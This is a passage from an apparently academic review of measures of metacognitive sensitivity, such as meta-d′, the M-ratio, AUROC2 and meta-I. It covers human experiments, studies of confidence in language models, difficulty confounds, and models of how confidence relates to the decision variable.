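Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large sets of human confidence ratings. Five were phi, gamma, AUROC2, meta-d′ and the difference in mean confidence between correct and wrong answers. Ten more came from dividing each of these five by the value that signal detection theory predicts for it, as the M-ratio does, or from subtracting that value. The last two came from explicit models of how noise enters a confidence rating.

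Rahnev first tested the measures by artificially corrupting a small share of trials, lowering confidence by one point where the answer was correct and raising it by one point where it was wrong. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, with 3,000 trials per person, average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98 when 2% of trials were changed, and to 0.72 when 6% were changed. Rahnev concludes that all the measures are valid, meaning that they respond to the link between confidence and accuracy. Because the corruption alters that link directly, the test cannot show whether a measure also responds to the monitor's access to the decider.

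The measures differed much more in how strongly other factors affected them. The table gives the average effects, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), of making the task easier and of shifting ratings towards higher confidence. An ideal measure would have zeros in both columns. The last column gives the test-retest reliability between days with 400 trials per estimate, where 1 is perfect agreement.

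| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher ratings | Reliability between days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 | 0.71 |
| Phi | 1.34 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| AUROC2 | 2.29 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The uncorrected measures rose steeply on easier tasks, as expected from the ideal values of 0.66, 0.80 and 0.90. Dividing by d′ removed most of this effect and slightly overcorrected, while subtracting overcorrected more. The two model-based measures did about as well as the ratios, but one of them was much less precise than the rest, and noise can hide a measure's dependence on other variables. Rahnev found no significant effect of the decider's bias on any measure, though that experiment had only ten participants.

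Reliability is the M-ratio's main weakness. When Rahnev compared odd and even trials, every measure gave consistent results with at least 100 trials. But agreement between days was poor. The M-ratio's reliability was 0.16 with 50 trials and only 0.42 with 400. The uncorrected measures did better, perhaps only because they partly measure d′, which had a reliability of 0.84. These figures come from 70 people in a single dataset, so they need replication.

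Low reliability matters most for studies that correlate people's M-ratios with something stable, such as brain structure, and less for those that compare two conditions in the same people. It also doesn't show that the ratio is wrong on any given day, because reliability would also be low if people differed little in their efficiency. Rahnev adds that the M-ratio becomes unstable when d′ is near zero, because d′ is its denominator, and advises using tasks with a d′ above 1 (about 69% correct).

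### The model behind the M-ratio

The M-ratio is supposed to be independent of the decider's ability, criterion and confidence thresholds. Rausch, Hellmann and Zehetleitner (2026) tested this in *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* by simulating six models of how confidence arises. The M-ratio was independent of all three in only one model. In each of the other five, it depended on them under some parameter settings, and with settings fitted to real data the correlations ranged from negligible to very large. A difference in M-ratio between two conditions might therefore reflect a difference in any of the three.

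This is consistent with the result that a lossless reader always has an M-ratio of 1. The difficulty comes when the ratio is not 1, because its behaviour then depends on how the monitor lost or gained information.

The model that passed is the only one of the six in which the M-ratio is fully independent of the other quantities. In this model, the monitor receives the decider's answer but none of its evidence. It draws a new, independent sample from a normal distribution, truncated to exclude values that would contradict that answer. The common description of the M-ratio as the share of the decider's evidence that reaches the monitor therefore doesn't fit this model.

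The fitted M-ratio of a recomputing monitor can depend on its confidence thresholds. In one example, the monitor assesses each photograph itself, with independent noise and a d′ of 1.19, and its confidence is the strength of its evidence for the classifier's answer. If it gives "high" to 14% of the classifier's errors, the fitted M-ratio is 0.91. If its threshold is lower and it gives "high" to 67% of the errors, the M-ratio is 1.24. The monitor has the same information in both cases. The M-ratio changes because the monitor's curve has a slightly different shape from the curves that the method fits to it.

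One response is to measure information directly, without the model. Meta-I, which Peter Dayan introduced in 2023, is the mutual information between confidence and correctness. It measures how much, on average, learning the confidence in an answer reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. In the type-2 table at the start of this section, the uncertainty about correctness is 0.63 bits, and learning whether confidence was high or low removes 0.085 bits of it. The calculation needs no assumption about noise and works for any kind of task. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (Fitousi, 2025) applies measures of this type to judgments about whether faces match.

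Meyen, Göppert and Franz, in *How to Interpret Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition?*, argue that measures built on signal detection theory can fail to separate the two kinds of performance. But a measure that avoids the model also loses the benchmark the model supplies. An ideal monitor with two ratings scores 0.085 / 0.63, or 13%. For a decider with d′ = 1, the same ideal monitor with the same threshold scores only 4%. So dividing by the uncertainty about correctness does not remove the influence of the decider's ability. Other measures in the family use other corrections. Knecht, Franz and Meyen, in *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, plan to apply Rahnev's tests to several of them, which Rahnev did not include.

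### Meta-d′ for language models

Most studies of confidence in language models report an AUROC. Servajean and Servajean argue that these studies should use meta-d′ wherever possible, for the same reason psychologists do. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible answers: whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task.

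The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, significantly below 1 in every case. AUROC2 closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9, so AUROC2 and the M-ratio sometimes gave different rankings. DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences had a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio. Its ratings separated right from wrong answers better in absolute terms, but less well relative to its higher d′.

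Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, objects that meta-d′ has no clear meaning for open questions. A model asked for the capital of Australia does not choose between two classes of stimulus, so there is no d′ to divide meta-d′ by. Researchers can still compute the ratio by treating "correct" and "wrong" as the two classes and confidence as the evidence for "correct". But d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence by correctness, so the M-ratio comes out near 1 whatever the monitor is like.

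An earlier version of Cacioli's paper used the M-ratio, but the differences it showed between models almost perfectly followed how much the variability of the confidence signal differed between correct and wrong answers. Later versions replace the M-ratio with meta-I divided by the uncertainty about correctness. Cacioli applied this measure to 224,000 answers from four open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters each, using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the model's confidence in it. On trivia questions at the standard sampling setting, scores ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama-3.

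Keeping only the more confident half of a model's answers raised accuracy by 26 points for Llama-3 Base and by 17 for Gemma-2. The four models ranked in the same order by this gain as by their scores. AUROC2 also gave that order, so it would have worked just as well on these data.

The paper's history also shows how errors in marking answers can distort type-2 measures. Two versions reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. But the automatic marking often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, so it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and only 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral fell from the highest score to third of four, and the relationship with accuracy disappeared on a second set of questions. Cacioli withdrew the claim and cautions that some uneven marking errors remain. Every measure in this section depends on knowing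 which answers were right, so a marking error can look exactly like a failure of the monitor.

Servajean and Servajean use meta-d′ only for two-choice tasks and acknowledge that its assumptions may not hold for open questions, so Cacioli's objection doesn't apply to their experiments. However, the sentences in those experiments varied in difficulty, and mixing easy and hard trials can inflate an M-ratio.

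The objection applies more directly to *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which examined how the rating scale affects the result. Language models used few of the values on the usual 0–100 scale. For each of six models, the three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of all ratings, and most were round numbers. With a 0–20 scale, the reported M-ratio rose for all six models and for a seventh added as a check. It rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Restricting the scale to 60–100 lowered GPT-5.2's M-ratio to 0.69. The models' accuracy stayed about the same when the scale became finer or coarser.

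These may not be M-ratios in Maniscalco and Lau's sense. The questions included four-way multiple choice and arithmetic with free answers. Dai and Wang compute d′ from how often confidence exceeds a threshold on correct and on wrong answers, and their stated formula for meta-d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), which is type-2 d′. As the table of thresholds showed, that quantity can change when only the willingness to say "high" changes. Dai and Wang converted every scale to run from 0 to 1 and counted a rating as high if it exceeded 0.90, or 0.95 in a second analysis. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, which it gave to 42% of its answers. Those answers fall exactly on the second threshold, so a new scale could easily move many of them across it.

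Part of the effect could plausibly be real. A monitor with detailed information has to report it on the scale the question offers, and a scale with too few usable levels loses some of that detail. Any measure based on ratings therefore reflects both the monitor and the reporting format. A low score might mean that the model lacked the information, or only that the format kept the model from reporting it.

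### What an M-ratio of 1 leaves open

An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones as well as a lossless reading of the decision variable would. It doesn't show that the monitor read the decision variable, even though the ideal monitor gets its score that way.

Suppose instead that the monitor is a second classifier, with independent noise and no connection to the first one's internal states. It has a d′ of 1.19 and would label only 72% of the photographs correctly on its own, compared with the first classifier's 84%. It gives "high" when it agrees with the first classifier's answer and "low" when it disagrees, so it gives "high" to 72% of the correct answers and 28% of the wrong ones. At that false-alarm rate, the ideal reader would have a hit rate of 73%. The second classifier's M-ratio is 0.98.

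With finer ratings, the second classifier's AUROC2 is 0.80, the same as the ideal reader's. If the photographs become harder or easier and the second classifier's d′ stays at 59% of the first's, the two AUROC2 values still match to two decimal places. Both are 0.66 when the first classifier's d′ is 1, and 0.90 when it is 3. A monitor could therefore keep an M-ratio close to 1 across a wide range of tasks and still be a mediocre outside observer.

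The two curves differ slightly in shape. At a false-alarm rate of 14%, the hit rate is 55% for the second classifier and 59% for the ideal reader. At a false-alarm rate of 67%, the hit rates are 95% and 92%, respectively. A researcher could detect this difference with several thousand trials. But the comparison assumes that both classifiers' noise is exactly normal and independent, and small departures from either assumption could produce differences just as large.

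A low score is also weak evidence that a monitor lacks access. If the first classifier were guessing at random, even a perfect reader of its decision variable would have an AUROC2 of 0.5, because nothing in the classifier's state would distinguish its correct guesses from its incorrect ones. *How to measure metacognition* describes a similar case in people. Someone with a vivid hallucination may report it with great confidence, which the experimenter will count as a confident error. The rating could accurately reflect the person's internal state, but the experimenter scores it by whether the report matched what was really there.

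## Separating internal states from stimulus difficulty and from correctness

Type-2 scores depend not only on the monitor's access to the decider but also on how much the trials vary in difficulty and whether the decider is right about the world. A test for internal access has to separate the decider's internal state from trial difficulty and from correctness.

### Pooling easy and hard trials

In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 trials are easy (95% correct) and half are hard (55% correct), and the difficulty monitor rates every easy trial 0.95 and every hard trial 0.55. The decider gets 475 easy trials and 275 hard ones right. The higher rating therefore goes to 475 of its 750 correct answers, a type-2 hit rate of 0.63, and to 25 of its 250 errors, a false-alarm rate of 0.10. With a single point on the curve, the AUROC2 is (1 + 0.63 − 0.10)/2, or about 0.77. Within each difficulty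 level, every answer has the same rating, so the AUROC2 is 0.5.

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ makes the problem worse. Across all trials, the decider is right 75% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.35. The difficulty monitor's hit and false-alarm rates give a meta-d′ of 2.45, so its M-ratio is 1.8. A monitor that reads the decision variable without loss on the same trials, and responds "high" when it lies more than one unit from the criterion, has an M-ratio of only about 1.1. Both ratios exceed 1 because the formulas assume that every trial has the same d′, but mixing trials of different difficulty raises the ratio far more for the difficulty monitor, which has no access to the decision variable.

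*No Answer Needed* (2025) describes real difficulty monitors called "assessors", which are classifiers that predict whether a particular language model will answer a question correctly. An assessor works from a numerical summary of the question's text produced by a separate model, so it receives nothing from the model it rates, not even its answer.

A signal taken directly from a model can also mostly track question difficulty. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, had five language models answer the same mathematics and science questions many times. They scored each response by the average gap in log-probability between the most probable token and the twentieth most probable. Correct responses scored higher than incorrect ones in 80.1% of pairs from different questions, but in 58.3% of pairs from the same question. The usual pooled AUROC, 0.799, barely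 reflected the weaker same-question result because 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

Part of the gap comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues measured how well a model's average score on each question ranked the questions by accuracy. This figure fell from 0.740 to 0.666 when they kept only the questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The comparable figure for ranking responses to the same question was 0.615, and the remaining difference was no longer clearly above zero. However, timing supports the interpretation that the scores reflect question difficulty. Scores from the first 1,000 tokens ranked the questions about as well as scores from longer stretches, but scores from short opening stretches were close to chance at identifying the correct responses to a given question. The information that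 distinguished those responses appeared mainly near the end.

### How staircases inflate type-2 scores

Psychologists often vary difficulty on purpose. A staircase procedure makes the stimulus harder after a run of correct answers and easier after an error, which keeps all participants' accuracy at about the same level. Researchers adopted it in studies of metacognition because type-2 sensitivity rises with accuracy. Rahnev and Fleming (2019) point out in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* that the staircase also mixes easy and hard trials.

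Mixing easy and hard stimuli can inflate measures of metacognitive sensitivity. In an extreme case, half the trials show a stimulus with no contrast, so people guess and get 50% right, and the other half show it at full contrast, so everyone gets 100% right. Overall accuracy is 75%, the same as for a single intermediate contrast. Anyone can give low confidence ratings to the invisible stimuli and high ratings to the obvious ones. This produces a type-2 hit rate of 67% with no false alarms, and an AUROC2 of 0.83, even though nobody has distinguished correct answers from errors within either kind of trial.

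To see how much this matters in practice, Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed an experiment from 2010. On each trial, people saw two displays of striped patches and said which one contained a patch of higher contrast, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A staircase adjusted the contrast in steps of three percentage points to keep accuracy near 71%. The analysis covered 31 people with 500 trials each. For each person, Rahnev and Fleming calculated five measures on three sets of trials: those at the contrast the person saw most often (122 trials on average), those at that contrast and its two neighbours (320), and all 500.

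All five measures were significantly higher for the full set than for the single contrast. AUROC2 rose by 0.034, phi by 0.047, meta-d′ by 0.24, the M-ratio by 0.18 and the difference between meta-d′ and d′ by 0.25. Each increase was about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The decider's d′ did not differ significantly between the sets, and the results held when Rahnev and Fleming drew equal numbers of trials from each set. On the usual reading of the M-ratio, an increase of 0.18 would make a 30% loss of evidence look like a 12% loss.

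The increase was also greater for people whose staircases had varied more, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.50. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people with more variable staircases also had lower scores at the single contrast. The increase is the full-set score minus the single-contrast score, so a low single-contrast score helps to produce a large increase. Rahnev and Fleming note that they can't tell whether poor metacognition makes people's answers more erratic or a varied sequence of stimuli disturbs their ratings.

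The inflation also doesn't show that people monitor only difficulty, because even a lossless reader's M-ratio rises a little in a mixture, as the example above showed. The ratio rises further when confidence has its own noise. Variation in the stimulus acts like extra sensory noise, which lowers d′ more than it lowers meta-d′. Rahnev and Fleming don't think this is the main cause of their result, because it would have lowered AUROC2, phi and meta-d′.

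They advise using one level of difficulty, or computing the measures separately at each level and averaging them. Controlling difficulty is easier with striped patches than with photographs of faces or scenes, because some faces are harder to recognise than others. Even with perfectly matched stimuli, people improve with practice and their attention wanders. Someone who knew only that they had been tired for the past ten minutes could lower their confidence ratings and gain some type-2 sensitivity without examining any individual decision.

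### Repeating the same stimulus

*How to measure metacognition* attributes fluctuations in accuracy and confidence at constant difficulty to noise inside the observer. Such fluctuations appear in *Human VMPFC encodes early signatures of confidence in perceptual decisions*, where 24 people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. The share of dots moving together stayed the same throughout, and people were right 75% of the time, yet they tended to use the full nine-point confidence scale.

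Constant difficulty doesn't guarantee identical stimuli, though. Dots in such displays have random positions, so one cloud may happen to suggest leftward motion more strongly than another. An outside observer could pick up on that. The double-pass method deals with this by showing exactly the same stimulus twice. Neri (2018), in *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, used it with rows of bars of random brightness. In each block of 50 trials, the last 25 repeated the first 25 in a new order. The observer's answer depends on the sign of

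d_ext + ε_int,

where d_ext is the part of the evidence that comes from the stimulus, and so is the same both times, and ε_int is internal noise that changes. From the overall accuracy and the share of pairs with matching answers, Neri estimated the size of the internal noise relative to the variation from the stimulus. A decider with no internal noise gives the same answer to every repeat, as *Flexible categorization in perceptual decision making* notes, while one that ignores the stimulus agrees with itself half the time. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* relies on the same reasoning: if the stimulus is identical, inconsistent answers must come from inside.

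The method extends to confidence ratings. In *Forgetting in visual working memory*, each of four confidence levels covers a range of the internal response. If the response to a stimulus is r_e, the internal noise has standard deviation σ_i, and the boundaries of level k are c_(k−1) and c_k, the probability of a rating at level k is

Φ((c_k − r_e)/σ_i) − Φ((c_(k−1) − r_e)/σ_i).

Because r_e is the same on both passes and the noise is independent, the probability of any pair of ratings for a stimulus is the product of the probabilities of the two ratings. Averaging over stimuli gives the expected agreement, and matching this to the observed agreement gives σ_i. This measures how much of the variation is internal, but it can't show that the ratings come from the decider's internal response, because the model assumes that they do.

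Suppose a noisy classifier classifies the same clear photograph of a wolf a thousand times. Its decision variable has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so it answers "wolf" 84% of the time and "dog" 16%. The reading monitor gives "high" when the decision variable is more than one unit from the criterion. The recomputing monitor is the second classifier from before, with a d′ of 1.19 and independent noise, and gives "high" when it reaches the same answer as the first. The difficulty monitor gives "high" when the photograph is clear. The table shows how often each monitor gives "high", with the "wolf" answers split by whether the margin was below or above one unit.

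| Monitor | After "dog" | After "wolf", narrow margin | After "wolf", wide margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 14% | 0% | 100% |
| Recomputing | 28% | 72% | 72% |
| Difficulty | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Comparing "wolf" answers with "dog" answers is enough to identify the difficulty monitor, because its confidence is the same for both. The recomputing monitor's confidence does differ between them, because it usually computes the right answer itself. Only comparing narrow margins with wide ones distinguishes the recomputing monitor from the reading monitor.

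We can now state the criterion. Write S for the stimulus, A for the answer and C for the confidence. The monitor meets the criterion if, for some stimulus s and answer a,

P(C | S = s, A = a, X_act = x) ≠ P(C | S = s, A = a)

for some values x of the decision variable that are consistent with that answer. In words, confidence still depends on the decision variable once we know the stimulus and the answer. Fixing the stimulus removes everything that a monitor could work out from the photograph. Fixing the answer matters too, because a recomputing monitor's confidence depends on the answer, which in turn depends on X_act.

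The criterion does not use correctness, which is its most important difference from the measures discussed so far. Once the photograph and the answer are fixed, the answer is either right every time or wrong every time, so a type-2 measure cannot compare right answers with wrong ones. The criterion is defined directly in terms of X_act, so applying it requires measuring X_act.

Researchers can't read people's internal states directly, so they use substitutes such as response times or brain activity. Response times are a poor substitute. People tend to answer slowly when the evidence is close to their decision criterion, but outside observers can also measure that delay, and a person may lower a confidence rating just because the answer took a long time. Brain recordings avoid this problem, but drifting alertness can change both the decision variable and confidence, making them correlated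 even if neither affects the other. A monitor that recomputes the answer instead of reading the decider's state can also meet the criterion for tracking internal states if it shares some of the decider's noise.

### A network without internal noise

A trained classifier in ordinary use has no internal noise, so its margin is a function of the photograph, X_act = f(s), and fixing the stimulus also fixes X_act. With only one value of x to consider, the two sides of the criterion are equal for every monitor. Even a confidence head whose only input is the margin would show no dependence on it. That doesn't mean the head lacks access, because the comparison can detect dependence only when X_act varies.

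Using different photographs of equal difficulty doesn't solve the problem. The margin then varies, but a separate network could compute it from each photograph.

Rounding errors in computer hardware slightly change a model's internal state while the prompt stays the same, but they are probably too small to show whether a monitor follows the margin. At temperature zero, a language model always picks its most probable token, so its output should be repeatable, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still give varying results. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding. A computer's sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order of addition, which depends on which other requests the hardware processes at the same time. The difference can change the chosen token when the top two scores are almost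 equal. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and found that 32-bit arithmetic brought the variation close to zero.

The obvious alternative with language models is random sampling, in which the model computes a probability for each possible next token and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. For a one-token answer, the draw comes after the network has computed the probabilities, so the internal state that produced them is the same whether the draw gives "Paris" or "Lyon". We can test whether the model is more confident after one answer than after the other, but this tests sensitivity to the answer, and a recomputing monitor would pass.

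Longer responses do produce different internal states, because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, used this to test nine models on four sets of reasoning questions. Each model wrote 30 chains of reasoning per question and then assessed each one. The researchers measured how often a correct response had higher confidence than an incorrect response to the same question. The figure was 52.2% when the model stated its confidence as 0 or 1, and 62.3% when they used the probability that the model gave to "1". Of the four methods they tried, the stated 0 or 1 was the best calibrated after temperature scaling, but the worst at distinguishing correct from incorrect responses to the same question.

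The difficulty of the question can't explain those results, since the question was the same, but the text of the responses can. When the model assesses a response, the reasoning is part of its input, and anyone else could read it and look for mistakes. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that human evaluators more often saw signs of poor reasoning in the responses that the models had rated low, so at least some of the relevant information was visible in the text. If we hold the whole text constant, the model's internal state is constant again, and we still can't separate its effect from the text's.

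Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass, which varies the internal state while the input stays the same. Engineers normally use it only in training, but they can leave it on and show the classifier the same photograph many times. The margin will vary, and they can check whether the head's confidence varies with it among passes that gave the same answer. The head must receive its input from the same pass that produced the answer, because a head that gets a fresh pass is re-evaluating the photograph. If the missing units are in early layers that supply both the class scores and the head, both will change together, and the head could meet the criterion without receiving anything from the part of the classifier that determines the answer. A network with units missing may also behave differently from the one people use.

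Adding noise at a chosen point gives more control, and the result's meaning depends on that point. Noise added to the photograph makes a new photograph, which may be harder, so a difficulty monitor can respond to it. Noise added to a layer that the classifier and the head share has the same weakness as dropout in early layers. Noise added only to the class scores, after the head's path has separated from the classifier's, can affect the head's confidence only if the head receives the scores or the answer. If confidence then follows the margin among passes with the same answer, the head is using the scores. Otherwise, it may still be using an earlier part of the classifier. Noise can also push a network into states that no real photograph would produce, as can deliberate interventions on activations.

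### A faithful monitor of a mistaken decider

Fleming and Lau's case of the vivid hallucination shows that type-2 sensitivity can be low even when a person's confidence accurately reflects their experience. In a signal detection model, a few hallucinations are enough to produce this result. Suppose a noisy classifier distinguishes dogs from wolves with a d′ of 2, and a monitor reads its decision variable exactly, giving an AUROC2 of 0.80. Now suppose that on one dog trial in five, a fault adds four units to the decision variable, giving the classifier strong evidence for a wolf that isn't there. These faults affect only a tenth of all trials but produce about 40% of the errors, nearly all of them with high confidence. The AUROC2 drops to 0.51, even though the monitor still reads the decision variable exactly.

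There is some evidence that human confidence involves at least partly the same brain activity for real and imagined stimuli. In *Shared and Diverging Neural Dynamics Underlying False and Veridical Perception*, people reported how confident they were that a striped pattern had appeared, and on some trials the display contained only noise. A program trained to decode confidence from brain activity on the noise-only trials could also decode it on trials with a real pattern, and the reverse also worked. This fits a monitor that reads the percept, though it doesn't show where the confidence comes from.

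### Does confidence follow the percept or the stimulus?

Experimenters can produce milder errors on purpose. In *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, Caziot and Mamassian (2021) biased what people saw and tested whether their confidence followed the physical stimulus or the biased percept.

On each trial, sixteen observers, one of them an author, judged whether a striped pattern leaned left or right of vertical and whether a patch was red or green. They then chose which of the two answers was more likely to be correct. Comparing two answers avoids the problem that some people report high confidence more readily than others. Using two different tasks keeps people from just comparing how strong the two stimuli looked.

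In the first experiment, an adapter appeared for half a second before each test stimulus, and it changed from trial to trial. After an adapter that leaned 20° to the left, a vertical pattern seemed to lean right, so a pattern had to lean slightly left to look vertical. The colour task used a strongly red or green adapter in the same way. People were least confident when the pattern looked vertical to them. If their confidence had depended on the physical tilt, they would have been least confident when the pattern was truly vertical.

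The second experiment changed people's expectations instead of using adapters. In some blocks of trials the patterns mostly leaned left, and in others they mostly leaned right. The colour task had mostly green and mostly red blocks. The table gives the average shift in each type of response, in units of the observer's sensory noise.

| Source of the bias | Task | Percept | Response time | Confidence |
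|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Orientation | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Adapter | Colour | 2.14 | 2.00 | 1.78 |
| Expectation | Orientation | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Expectation | Colour | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.11 |

Expectations didn't significantly bias the colour judgments, so that row provides little evidence about confidence. In the other three rows, the shifts in confidence did not differ significantly from the shifts in the percept. Caziot and Mamassian also calculated each stimulus's objective distance from true vertical or neutral grey, and its subjective distance from the point that looked vertical or neutral to that observer. Subjective distance predicted people's confidence choices in both experiments. Objective distance did not significantly improve the prediction, although with 16 observers a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

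They propose that confidence estimates self-consistency, the probability that the observer would give the same answer if the same stimulus appeared again, and conclude that it does not estimate the probability of being correct. They therefore suggest scoring confidence against self-consistency. In their simulation of an observer with a biased criterion, the area under the type-2 curve was larger when they scored confidence against the observer's usual answer to the stimulus instead of the correct answer.

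Scoring confidence this way removes the penalty for a steady bias. It doesn't help with the occasional hallucination, because the usual answer to the photograph would still be "dog". It also doesn't solve the difficulty problem. People answer easy items more consistently than hard ones, so a difficulty monitor would score well on self-consistency too.

A more serious objection to treating these results as evidence of internal access is that a bias arising before the decider and the monitor separate will affect both. Suppose the adapter shifts the visual signal by 0.8 units, and a decider and a recomputing monitor then evaluate the shifted signal, each with its own noise. The tilt at which the decider is evenly split and the tilt at which the monitor is least confident both move by 0.8 units. The monitor reproduces the result Caziot and Mamassian found without receiving the decision variable.

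They concede most of this for the adapters, saying that the result was to be expected if confidence and perception use the same evidence. They find the experiment on expectations more surprising, because people might have leaned towards one answer while sensing that something was wrong. But they interpret it as showing that expectations change what people see, in which case this bias could also arise before answers and confidence separate. They also cite a 2020 study by Locke and colleagues, in which expectations did not always shift confidence. If a bias shifts answers but not confidence, that would suggest that it enters after the two have separated, or that people can correct for it in their ratings.

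Caziot and Mamassian used the stimulus, the adapter and the observer's average biases to compute the subjective distance, so it has the same value every time those conditions recur. The analysis therefore can't show whether confidence followed the decision variable on a particular trial. The experiments do rule out both a monitor that responds only to the physical tilt and one that evaluates the pattern by a route the bias doesn't affect.

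### Confidence that belongs to the item

A good deal of confidence is consistent from one person to the next, which we might not expect if it came mostly from each person's private internal state on each occasion. Koriat and Yehudai (2026), in *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*, report an earlier finding by Koriat that people are reliably more confident on some general knowledge questions than on others, whichever answer they choose. A monitor that tracked question difficulty would produce this pattern. Koriat's explanation was that some questions come from familiar subjects or bring more thoughts to mind.

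One person's confidence in a choice also predicts what other people will choose. Koriat and Yehudai reanalysed two perceptual tasks with 40 pairs each. Participants judged which of two irregular lines was longer in one task and which of two shapes had the larger area in the other. The more confident people were in a choice, the more of the other participants had made the same choice, with average correlations of 0.28 for lines and 0.35 for shapes.

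This link was stronger for some items than for others, so they checked whether it was strong for the same items in different groups of people. When they split the participants in half, the items' correlations in one half predicted those in the other for shapes (0.42) but not significantly for lines (0.12). Between Israeli and Japanese participants, the agreement was 0.33 for lines and 0.44 for shapes. The agreement was moderate, and inconsistent for lines, but it suggests that some stimuli lead people in different countries to rely on similar cues.

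People can be more confident in an answer that most others also choose, even when it is wrong. Koriat deliberately used many items on which most people choose the wrong answer. On those items, people who were more confident were less likely to be right. A type-2 measure would count this as a failure of monitoring, although on Koriat's account confidence reflects the same thing on these items as on all the others.

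On that account, a person considering an item samples cues from a pool that people of similar background share. They choose the answer that most of the cues support, and their confidence depends on how strongly the cues agree. If this is right, confidence does depend on an internal state, the cues that came to mind on this occasion. Confidence looks like a property of the item because everyone draws from much the same pool. A deterministic classifier is an extreme example. Its margin is an internal state, yet all copies of the classifier would have the same margin for the same photograph.

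Shared differences between items show that someone else who has seen the item could predict much of the variation in confidence, but not that people lack access to their own decisions. An experiment that pools items will attribute all of this predictable variation to the monitor. Koriat's model also predicts how confidence will vary when the person and the item are both held constant. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* gives the example of someone who is asked seven times whether they would rather jog or swim. They should be more confident when they give their more frequent answer.

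Signal detection theory predicts the same for the repeated photograph of the wolf. The decision variable is on average 1.29 units from the criterion when the classifier gives its usual answer, "wolf", and 0.53 units when it answers "dog". A monitor based only on the photograph's difficulty would give both answers the same confidence. A recomputing monitor would usually get "wolf" too, so it would give that answer more confidence than "dog".

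## First-order, hierarchical and second-order models of confidence

Reading monitors and recomputing monitors can both favour the usual answer to a repeated photograph, so to compare them we need to specify how X_conf, the confidence variable the monitor works from, relates to X_act, the decision variable. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) sets out three models that differ mainly in this relationship.

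### Three models of confidence

Let w be +1 if the photograph shows a wolf and −1 if it shows a dog, with both equally likely. In all three models, X_act has a normal distribution with mean w and standard deviation σ_act. The decider's answer, a, is +1 ("wolf") if X_act is above zero and −1 ("dog") otherwise. With σ_act = 1, this is the familiar classifier with d′ = 2 and an accuracy of 84%. Confidence is the probability that a = w, given the information available to the monitor.

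In the first-order model, the monitor and the decider use the same quantity:

X_conf = X_act,

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X_conf|/σ_act²)).

When σ_act = 1, this is the signal detection formula for confidence. Confidence then can't go below 0.5, because evidence that favoured a dog would have produced the answer "dog".

In the post-decisional model, more evidence arrives after the answer:

X_conf = X_act + X_new,

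confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2aX_conf/σ_act²)),

where X_new is a fresh sample with the same mean and standard deviation as X_act. Suppose X_act is 0.3, so the decider answers "wolf", and X_new then comes out at −1.1. The total is −0.8, and confidence in "wolf" drops to 0.17.

The second-order model has two separate variables. X_act and X_conf both have mean w, their standard deviations are σ_act and σ_conf, and the correlation between them is ρ. The monitor has X_conf and the answer, but not X_act. It applies Bayes' rule:

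P(w | X_conf, a) ∝ P(w | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, w).

To get the last term, the monitor considers every value that X_act might have had, given X_conf and a supposed w, and adds up the probability of those that would have led to the answer a. For normal variables and the answer "wolf", the result is

P("wolf" | X_conf = y, w) = Φ( [w + ρ(σ_act/σ_conf)(y − w)] / [σ_act√(1 − ρ²)] ).

Suppose the standard deviations are 1, ρ = 0.6, and the decider answers "wolf" when X_conf is −0.5. Based on X_conf alone, the probability of a wolf is only 27%. But at this value of X_conf, the decider would answer "wolf" 55% of the time if the photograph showed a wolf, and only 19% of the time if it showed a dog. Taking the answer into account therefore raises the probability of a wolf to 51%, which is the monitor's confidence and just enough to outweigh its own evidence for a dog.

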